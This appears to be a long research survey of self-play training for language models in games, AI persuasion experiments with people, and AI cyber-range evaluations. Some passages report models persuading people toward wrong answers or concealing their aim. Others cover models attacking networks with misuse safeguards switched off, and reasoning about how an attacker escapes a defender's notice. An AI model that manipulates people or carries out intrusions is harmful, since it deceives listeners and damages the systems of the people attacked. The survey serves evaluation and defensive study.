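In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the training opponent. They used their method, SCO-PAL, to train Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on six games: Breakthrough, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which uses a three-card deck), liar's dice and Nim. The opponent was a player that moved at random, a copy of the model, or a tree-search program that simulates possible continuations before each move. The researchers set the search program to six strengths, from 5 to 1,000 simulations.

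The model first played 1,000 games of each type against the chosen opponent. For every move in every position, the researchers calculated how often the model went on to win. They then fine-tuned it to imitate moves that led to a win more than half the time, and in a second stage trained it to prefer those moves over the others.

Playing against a copy gave the best results. The untrained model scored 57% against the random player, counting a tie as half a win, and between 5% and 35% against the search program, depending on the program's strength. When one side is much stronger, it keeps winning in the same few ways, so the games contain fewer distinct moves. Games against a strong opponent also contain very few winning moves. Playing against a copy gives the most varied mix of good and bad moves. Zhang and colleagues tried to compensate by duplicating examples from games against the weakest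 search program, but this made the model worse.

After self-play training, the model's average score against the April 2024 version of GPT-4 rose from 28.4% to 54.76%, but scores varied widely between games. In Nim, which has a simple perfect strategy, the trained model scored 37% against GPT-4 and only 59% against random moves. Against the strongest search program, its average rose from 5.8% to 10.6%, mostly because of Kuhn poker, and it still lost every game of Connect Four and Nim.

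Although this was self-play, the opponent did not adapt, because the model played all its training games against a frozen copy of itself before any learning took place. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of an opponent of about equal strength, not of one that adapts as the learner improves. Repeating the process against earlier versions improved the score at first, but it slipped in the third round.

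Imitating better players also raised the model's score considerably. Zhang and colleagues recorded games between two search programs and had the model copy the moves that tended to win. Copying the weakest version of the program helped most, probably because its play was closest to what the model could already do. Self-play after this imitation added 2.4 percentage points against the strongest search program.

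### One model in both seats

Other researchers let the opponent change continuously. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game. A single model plays both sides, so each update changes both players. Its instructions tell it which player it is, and on each turn it writes out its reasoning and then a move. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1, and both receive 0 for a draw.

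A player may win because of a good seat rather than good play, so SPIRAL keeps a separate running average of results, called a baseline, for each seat in each game. After a game with result *R*, it updates the baseline *b* to 0.95*b* + 0.05*R*. It then calculates the advantage, *R* − *b*, and makes everything the player wrote more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

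Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe wins 70% of games, draws 10% and loses 20%. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the baseline will be about 0.5 for the first player and −0.5 for the second. A win then has an advantage of 0.5 for the first player and 1.5 for the second. A draw has an advantage of −0.5 for the first player and 0.5 for the second, who usually loses. With one shared baseline of 0, neither player would learn anything from a draw.

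When Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines, the model stopped reasoning before its moves, and the text it wrote shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. Its accuracy on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, also average each seat's results separately, but they assign credit turn by turn. They add a cooperative game, Mini Hanabi, in which players hint to each other about which cards to play and share a point for each card played correctly. Each turn gets credit for the points scored on that turn and later, minus that seat's average. If a player's four turns bring the team 0, 1, 0 and 1 points, the first two turns get credit for 2 points and the last two for 1, before the average is subtracted. A helpful early hint can therefore earn credit for cards played later, and a late mistake gets none for points already scored.

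### Why self-play stalls in conversation

These methods worked in games with a handful of legal moves. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the Impasse* that the methods stalled in games that players win by talking. They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on three games. In Don't Say It, each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. In Negotiation, players trade five resources that they value differently, and the player whose holdings end up worth more wins. In Two Dollar, players split a sum of money under hidden constraints.

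In Negotiation, ordinary self-play lengthened the smaller model's games and raised its training reward, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini 2.0 model fell. The two copies of the model had settled into a routine in which almost every game ended the same way. If every game ends in a draw, for instance, every result equals the baseline of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. There may be far better ways to bargain, but the copies are unlikely to find them by chance among all the things they could say.

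Wang and colleagues' remedy, called DEPT, first detects the stall. It measures the variety of outcomes, *H*, which is 0 if all games end the same way and 1 if wins, draws and losses are equally common. It also keeps a fast baseline that follows recent results and a slow one that reflects a longer history. The two differ while the model is changing and converge when it stops. The strength of the intervention is

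*c* = (1 − tanh|*b*_fast − *b*_slow|) × √(1 − *H*),

which is close to 1 only when results are both stable and uniform. As *c* rises, the method replaces the normal baseline with an artificial one. For the commonest outcome, this is the highest value the fast baseline has ever reached, and for the other outcomes it is the lowest.

Suppose nearly all games are draws and the fast baseline has ranged from −0.5 to 0.3. At full strength, the advantage is −0.3 instead of 0 for a draw, 1.5 instead of 1 for a rare win, and −0.5 instead of −1 for a rare loss. This pushes the model away from routine play and towards whatever produced the rare wins.

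In Negotiation, the smaller model's average win rate against three models from OpenAI and Google rose to 32.4%, compared with 16.8% for SPIRAL's method and 20.7% for MARSHAL's. It won 56.7% of its games of Don't Say It, compared with 45.9% for SPIRAL's method. Draws do not count as wins, so a win rate below 50% does not mean that the model usually lost. Against GPT-5.1, the strongest of the three opponents, it won 17.8% of negotiations. In a harder version of Negotiation with randomised values, its average win rate fell to 15.4%, compared with 14.5% for an ordinary method. Much of the improvement was therefore specific to the game the model had practised.

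The opponent adapted throughout the failed runs, so an adapting opponent alone did not produce better negotiators. DEPT kept the same opponent and changed which results the model learned from.

### Gains on mathematics and reasoning tests

SPIRAL's main purpose was to improve reasoning outside games. Liu and colleagues gave five models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge before and after training on the three games. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on 25,000 records of winning play from games that the larger Qwen3-32B played against itself.

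| Model | Before training | After imitating game records | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The three base models, which had received no training as assistants, gained 8 to 10.5 percentage points, while the other two gained 2 points or less. Base models often reason untidily and give answers in the wrong form, so self-play may largely have brought out abilities that ordinary later training would also bring out. Training the smallest model on Kuhn poker alone raised its score to 43.4% and produced almost all of its total gain. Such a tiny game seems unlikely to contain much strategy that is useful in algebra. *Stratagem* (2026), which describes a later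 form of game self-play, also reports that training on several games gave the best results on six of nine tests.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned general habits of reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 label patterns in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These results fit the explanation, but any training that rewarded careful reasoning could have produced the same habits.

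MARSHAL started from Qwen3-4B, which could already reason at length, and its gains were smaller. Yuan and colleagues tested their models alone, in a system where models debate an answer, and in a system where models work together on one. The table gives average scores on seven tests.

| Training | Alone | Debating | Working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 72.5% | 79.1% |
| SPIRAL | 63.8% | 73.4% | 80.1% |
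| Tic-tac-toe only | 63.5% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Kuhn poker only | 61.4% | 74.5% | 81.5% |
| Mini Hanabi only | 62.1% | 73.7% | 81.5% |
| All three MARSHAL games | 62.8% | 76.0% | 82.2% |

When models debated or worked together, the largest improvement on any one test was 10 percentage points on AIME, a school mathematics competition, which is three more correct answers out of 30. Small differences between rows may be due to chance.

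Training on games does not always improve performance on other tasks. A model trained with SCO-PAL scored 70.7% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 70.5% before training. When Wang and colleagues ran SPIRAL's method on their conversational games, the smaller base model gained 3.7 points on reasoning tests, about a third of the gain that Liu and colleagues reported. With DEPT, it gained 7.6 points.

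### Did competition cause the gains?

Both SPIRAL and MARSHAL include a control in which the opponent stays fixed. SPIRAL trained models separately against a random player, Mistral Small 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model trained against the random player collapsed. Training against either language model improved reasoning scores at first, but they then levelled off below those from self-play. The model trained against Gemini won none of its games against it early in training and 62.5% near the end, while the self-play model won about half its games against a recent copy of itself throughout.

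Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit Gemini's habits and that only an opponent that improves forces real reasoning. But Gemini was also much too strong for the model at the start. When a learner loses every game, no result stands out from the average, just as when two copies draw every game. In self-play, the opponent both improves and matches the learner's strength, so we can't tell from the comparison with Gemini how much each contributes. A better control would use a series of frozen opponents, each about as strong as the learner when they play. SCO-PAL's success with a frozen copy suggests that equal strength accounts for at least part of the benefit.

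MARSHAL's control trained models against fixed expert programs. A model trained this way on tic-tac-toe became better at that game than the self-play model, scoring 88.0 when moving first, compared with 75.3, on a normalised scale. It did worse than the self-play model in most other games, including Connect Four, where it scored 20.4 when moving first, compared with 30.7. A model trained against a fixed poker opponent scored exactly zero in every other type of game, including Leduc hold'em, a larger poker game. That model had probably lost the ability to produce valid moves, rather than just playing with poor strategy, so its result is weak evidence about what models learn from opponents.

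Imitating game records achieved more than half of the self-play gain on both Qwen models, so much of the benefit was available without playing anyone. The rest of the gain may not come from having an opponent either. In self-play, a model also tries its own reasoning and learns from what succeeds, rather than copying another model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems lets a model learn this way without an opponent.

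Several results without competition point the same way:

- In MARSHAL, training only on cooperative Mini Hanabi raised the average when models worked together by 2.4 points, exactly as much as training only on Kuhn poker.
- Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding tasks and solves them, raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6% to 46.4% on seven mathematics tests, according to *R-Diverse* (2026).
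- *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained the same base model on a search program's rankings of possible moves. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%, and its win rate in unfamiliar games from 15% to 45%.

These gains are not directly comparable with SPIRAL's because the sets of tests differ. The search program also had to work out the consequences of moves in games, as the chess engine did for the network that copied it. Still, the results together make it unlikely that the improvement in mathematics comes from beating a rival. Practice at a suitable difficulty, with a reliable score at the end, seems to be enough, and self-play is a convenient way to provide it.

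### What this training does for bargaining

Liu and colleagues tested their models against Gemini 2.0 Flash in six games. The model trained by self-play on all three training games won 59.5% on average, up from 18.7% for the base model. An ordinary instruction-tuned model, with no self-play on these games, won 57.6%. In the trading game, the instruction-tuned model did better than a model trained by self-play on that game alone, winning 46.2% compared with 39.1%.

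Two studies had more success by training a model for one side of a sale. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model as the buyer. It kept its advantage against a GPT-5.4 seller that wasn't used in training, did better than much larger models in the same role, and never exceeded its budget. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a seller to bargain with several buyers, using a limited number of messages and without access to their budgets. It learned to open with high prices and probe for the richest buyers, and it earned more than frontier models did. Its advantage also held with unfamiliar styles of buyer.

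These results show that bargaining skill can carry over to new opponents, but not what happens when an opponent studies the model and changes tactics, which is the situation that exposed weaknesses in KataGo and DORA. SCO-PAL, SPIRAL, MARSHAL and DEPT leave the same question open, since their tests used fixed models and programs, and nobody trained an attacker against the finished models.

Most of the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading general-purpose models, and a method that corrects a small model's basic errors may do little for a model that no longer makes them. The games were also short and had clear rules for who won. In Wang and colleagues' game Negotiation, a trade that benefits both players still counts as a loss for the one who ends up with less, so training does not reward the model for finding the joint gains that make most real deals worthwhile.

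Unlike the others, Liao and colleagues tested their models with people, who could play up to 40 games each. They recruited crowdworkers for reliability and good English, not for bargaining skill. Their results show that a model trained by self-play can reach deals with ordinary people, which takes much less skill than outbargaining a professional.

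## Randomised trials of persuasion with people

Persuasion is the strongest apparent counter-example to the view that strategic skill requires training against opponents. General-purpose models now change people's minds in text conversations more effectively than champion debaters do. No developer is known to have trained these models against rival persuaders, but developers keep most details of the training secret.

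### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The researchers registered their plans for each experiment before collecting data. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

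A control group chatted with a model about a topic unrelated to politics. The table shows how much more each group of human persuaders moved opinion than these control chats did, and how much more the models moved it than the human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion, in points | Models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowdworkers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
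| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 crowdworkers who had competed over four rounds. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation. After allowing for chance, no individual crowdworker or debater was more persuasive than the models were on average.

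The fourth experiment measured donations to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

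In text conversations with strangers, the models beat the best people on average, which is the usual standard for "superhuman". Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that people trust a friend or doctor more than a stranger.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the models

The second experiment tested ways to close the gap. Debaters who returned for it had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have said at any point in those conversations.

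After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped at all. The models' lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1 when measured separately within each experiment. (The table's figure of 4.6 for uncoached debaters uses the models' average over three experiments.)

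Making the models write shorter messages and reply more slowly had a much larger effect. They normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to about 55 words and 92 seconds, their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The restricted models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, though their conversations had almost as many exchanges as before.

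Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers found no clear difference in persuasive effect between people and models when they held the number of claims constant. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75% of the variation, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

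The models' lead therefore seems to come from how much information they can deliver, rather than from anticipating what a rival would say. The evidence is incomplete, since the researchers limited length and speed together, and groups that made more claims may also have differed in other ways. But the result is hard to reconcile with the models having a deeper strategic understanding than the debaters, because that should have helped them somewhat in short messages too.

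The slowed models still matched elite debaters who had practised, done research and received coaching. Ordinary training was apparently enough to make each message as persuasive as an expert's, and the models' advantage over the debaters came from speed.

### Training on listeners' reactions

Researchers have also trained models to persuade, using the reactions of the people the models talked to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. It compared two training methods on open models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

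The first method was imitation, in which the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The models' effect rose by 0.26 points, but the increase could easily have been due to chance.

The second method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the other person's opinion, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points. The method raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

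The gain from this kind of selection depends on how much the drafts differ in their effects and how well the reward model predicts those effects. Suppose the true effects of the 12 drafts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and the reward model's predictions have a correlation of *r* with them. Choosing the draft with the highest prediction then improves on a random draft by about 1.63 × *r* × *σ*. If *σ* is 1 point and *r* is 0.5, the expected gain is 0.8 points for that reply. If the drafts are much alike, *σ* is small and even a perfect reward model can't add much. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is why the method added only 0.63 points on average to commercial models, whose replies tend to be more consistent.

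The imitation data contained only successful conversations, whereas a reward model can learn from failed ones as well. The reward model also had about six times as many conversations to learn from, so the comparison does not isolate one cause. In both methods, all the feedback came from listeners, and no opponent was trying to undo the persuader's work.

Training with other aims can also change how persuasive a model is. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size but given different later training by OpenAI, differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect. The researchers' trend line predicts a gain of 1.6 points from using ten times as much computing in a model's initial training. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points. Simply telling a model to be persuasive produced an effect of 8.3 points, while telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6. The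 instructions and training that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

### A listener is not an opponent

The 2026 trials are meant to help explain contests such as elections, in which rival campaigns address the same voters. But each conversation in the trials had only one persuader, and the researchers compared results afterwards. Participants had no reason to defend their original opinions, since they were paid the same whether or not they changed their minds, and nobody tried to change them back.

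A persuader who faces only a listener is much like the seller in the earlier discussion of logs, who can learn from past sales as long as customers keep responding the same way. The problem changes when someone else benefits if the persuader fails.

Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics, makes the difference precise. In the basic model, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, a sender commits to a rule for revealing information. The receiver knows the rule, works out what each message implies, and takes the action that best serves their own interests. Persuasion can succeed even though the receiver is perfectly rational and the sender never lies.

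Suppose a dealer has 100 used cars, of which 30 are sound, and buyers accept a car if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. They accept none without any information and 30 after a full inspection. The dealer can do better with a lenient inspection that passes all 30 sound cars and 30 of the 70 faulty ones. A car that passes is 50% likely to be sound, so buyers accept all 60, even though they know how lenient the inspection is.

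A rival who gains whenever a buyer refuses one of these cars could examine the cars that passed and publish a stricter certificate for just three of the sound ones. Only 27 of the other 57 are sound, or 47%, so buyers refuse them all and the dealer's sales fall from 60 to 3. Against such a rival, the dealer can guarantee at most 30 sales, by inspecting every car fully so that the rival has nothing to add. A dealer who had practised only on buyers would have learned the lenient inspection, which works best with buyers alone but sells almost nothing against this rival.

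Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to design the training of a 3-billion-parameter language model. The model argued for a claim, and a second language model played the listener, giving its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Reinforcement learning rewarded the persuader for moving the listener towards the claim. The listener reacted to each argument but did not learn during training, so it was a fixed stand-in for a person rather than an adversarial training partner.

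The table shows how many points the persuader moved three different listeners on average over three rounds of argument. The figures are for one of two training algorithms, and the other gave similar results.

| Listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Some of the skill carried over to listeners that the model had not trained with, so it had learned more than the quirks of one listener. But the choice of listener mattered far more than the training. Even before training, the persuader moved Mistral more than six times as far as Llama, so it is hard to guess how far it would move a person. Cheng and You had 45 people check whether the simulated listener's reactions were reasonable, but they did not test the trained persuader on people.

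In this experiment, only one persuader addressed the listener. The same kind of training could in principle include a rival, since theorists have extended Bayesian persuasion to several competing senders.

### A listener who can't be swamped

Some listeners are harder to persuade by simply telling them more. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game around such a listener in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* and tested OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. The persuader wants the listener to choose proposal A out of three. The listener knows only some of the facts and initially prefers another proposal, say C, but would choose B if it knew them all. To win, the persuader must reveal the right two facts and withhold those that favour B.

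The first listener was a simple program that always chose whichever proposal best fitted its assigned values and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked. The persuader could see the listener's values and knowledge from the start in one version of the game, but had to ask about them in the other.

| Listener | Listener's values and knowledge | o3's success rate | Human persuaders' success rate |
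|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Visible | 65% | 22% |
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Person with assigned values | Visible | 66% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |

o3 did no better than chance when the program's values were hidden. It revealed about twice as many facts as the human persuaders and asked fewer questions. It succeeded again when people replaced the program, although it asked a question in fewer than half of those games. Its lead over human persuaders in the last row could be due to chance, since each group played fewer than 50 of these games.

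Moore and colleagues also calculated what the program would have chosen after reading o3's conversations with people whose values were hidden. It would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2% of the conversations. The people almost never chose worse than the program would have, and sometimes chose better, so this result does not mean that o3 tricked them into bad choices. Much of o3's success came from the listeners' cooperation. Many volunteered what they wanted to know, and some may have favoured the persuader's proposal when it made them no worse off.

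These results suggest that a model can be very persuasive without being good at finding out what another agent knows and wants. Finding this out is more important against an opponent, who has reasons to hide it. How far the weakness persists in current models is less clear, because o3 is now old and the human persuaders succeeded in fewer than a third of games with the program.

### Listeners who learn to resist

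Listeners behave more like opponents when they have something to lose and meet the same persuader repeatedly. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader argued for one of two possible answers, sometimes the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for.

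Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Claude's advantage was larger when it argued for a wrong answer, succeeding 45.7% of the time compared with 35.4% for people. Claude's lead started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about 1 point per question, which would leave about 4 points by the last question. Human persuaders stayed equally effective throughout. A second model, DeepSeek v3, started about 7 points ahead of the human persuaders from the first experiment and lost 0.8 points per question.

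The decline came mainly from questions on which the models argued for the wrong answer. After staying at least 80% confident of the correct answer while Claude argued against it, quiz takers followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders saw no similar drop. Liu and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and people who saw through Claude once may simply have been harder to persuade from the start. Still, the pattern resembles the loss of a winning habit in rock-paper-scissors, because a confident style worked well at first and less well once people had seen it used for a false claim.

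A short warning can make people harder to persuade even before their first conversation with a model. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced the models' effect on opinions by 48%. Adding which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference.

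The effect of a warning depends on what it reveals. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure among 1,500 British adults. Without any disclosure, a chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points. Labelling it as AI did not reduce the effect, which was 13.1 points, probably because at least 98% of people in every group could already tell. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

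Warnings don't always work, however. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61% of shoppers chose a promoted product without a warning, compared with 55.5% of those who were briefed beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label. That difference could be due to chance. Shoppers may have had less reason to resist, since they may still like a promoted product.

The models in the two political studies could not adapt to the new resistance. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot had no information about which disclosure a person had seen. A persuader trained on people who had read the warning might recover some of the lost effect, for example by admitting its aim and presenting both sides. Such training would still use listeners rather than rivals, but the listeners' behaviour would have to keep up with the persuader's methods. A reward model fitted to unsuspecting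 people would keep rewarding replies that no longer worked.

A rival persuader could do more than a warning by answering particular claims as they came up. The closest test of this with language models is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that when the debaters speak in turn, the second has an advantage, as one would expect if hearing the other side's case helps a persuader answer it. But this advantage comes from speaking order, so it doesn't show whether training against a rival would have improved either debater.

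## Cyber-range tests with and without defenders

In computer security, an attacker can do much of the work without facing a defender. Finding a flaw in a program is similar to coding, because the program stays the same while the attacker studies it and a test shows whether the flaw is real. The work becomes strategic when a defender is watching. The attacker then has to escape notice, the defender has to tell an intruder from an ordinary user, and each does better by anticipating the other. A model that practised only on software could therefore become superhuman at finding flaws but still be easy for a defender to detect.

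A cyber range is a practice network, usually made of virtual machines, that reproduces an organisation's computers, accounts and services. Researchers let a model attack the network and record how far it gets. Even an elaborate range is static without defenders. A defender makes the test strategic, so running the same network with and without one should show how much an opponent affects the model's performance.

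### Networks without defenders

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, used two undefended ranges for much of 2026. The Last Ones is a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Cooling Tower is an industrial control system that takes seven steps to attack. In both, the attacker starts with access to the network.

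In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover of The Last Ones. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, the first model to finish Cooling Tower. The table also includes Zero Energy, a harder third range that AISI introduced later.

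| Range | Model | Reported | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
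| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were coming close to completing all of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

Models improved just as quickly on self-contained security puzzles, which are closer to coding than to a contest. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the puzzles models could solve 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. When AISI removed its limit on how much text a model could process, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a length.

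AISI warns that its first two ranges are easier targets than many real networks. They have no active defenders and lack common defensive tools, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alert. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

The missing penalty matters because it lets an agent keep trying without risk. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on these two ranges, compared seven models and found that progress rose by a similar amount each time the computing used during an attack was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. This pattern might not hold if defenders were watching.

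Suppose each attempt at a certain step succeeds 2% of the time. Without a defender, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success. Now suppose a defender notices 5% of the failed attempts and shuts the attacker out after noticing one. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or 29%, even with unlimited attempts. The attacker could raise this figure by making attempts that are more likely to succeed or harder to notice, but practice on an undefended range rewards only the first improvement.

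### A hardened network with no security team

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional research company. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, gave it much stronger protection than the earlier ranges, and planted no route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their misuse safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.

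The models had to do original research to get through, forming hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designing experiments to test those hypotheses and building their own tools. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

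But nobody was there to notice 15 hours of experiments, because Zero Energy has software that automatically protects individual machines but no security team and no human or AI that responds to incidents. Zorz lists other limits. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network also had no real users, whose ordinary activity might have hidden an intruder or been disrupted by one.

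Zero Energy is still a static environment, because its automatic protection doesn't adapt to the attacker. The two models may have practised against defenders during training, but this range didn't require any skill that such practice would specifically teach. The results suggest that a model doesn't need to train against opponents to reach expert level or beyond in the part of security that resembles coding, but they don't show whether it needs to for the strategic part.

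### The same networks with an AI defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same practice networks with and without an AI defender. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company that supplied one of the models, or for CYBER RANGES, which sells practice networks to governments and armed forces. Both companies would benefit from a finding that AI defenders work and that ranges need them.

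Claude Opus 4.6 was always the attacker. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model built to run on an organisation's own computers. Both sides received written instructions, and neither trained against the other. The defender had administrator access to the machines it protected, while the attacker had to discover the network.

In the first set of tests, the attacker had 60 minutes to capture "flags", which are pieces of data placed on the target machines.

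| Defence | Flags taken, 6-machine network | Flags taken, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender with control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The researchers summarise this as a drop from 100% to 0% on both networks, but without a defender the attacker took only 67% of the flags on the larger network. They also claim that defenders overall cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, but that range excludes the weaker defences. With a defender on a single machine, the attacker still took 60% to 70% of the flags, usually by going around that machine.

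The defenders' complete successes came mostly from preparing quickly. Without a defender, the attacker needed 22 to 29 minutes to take its first flag. The defenders finished their initial work in 3 to 15 minutes, largely by blocking connections to the machines. On the larger network, this made every server unreachable. The researchers counted flags and did not score whether the servers still worked, so a defence that also locked out the company's own customers would receive a full score.

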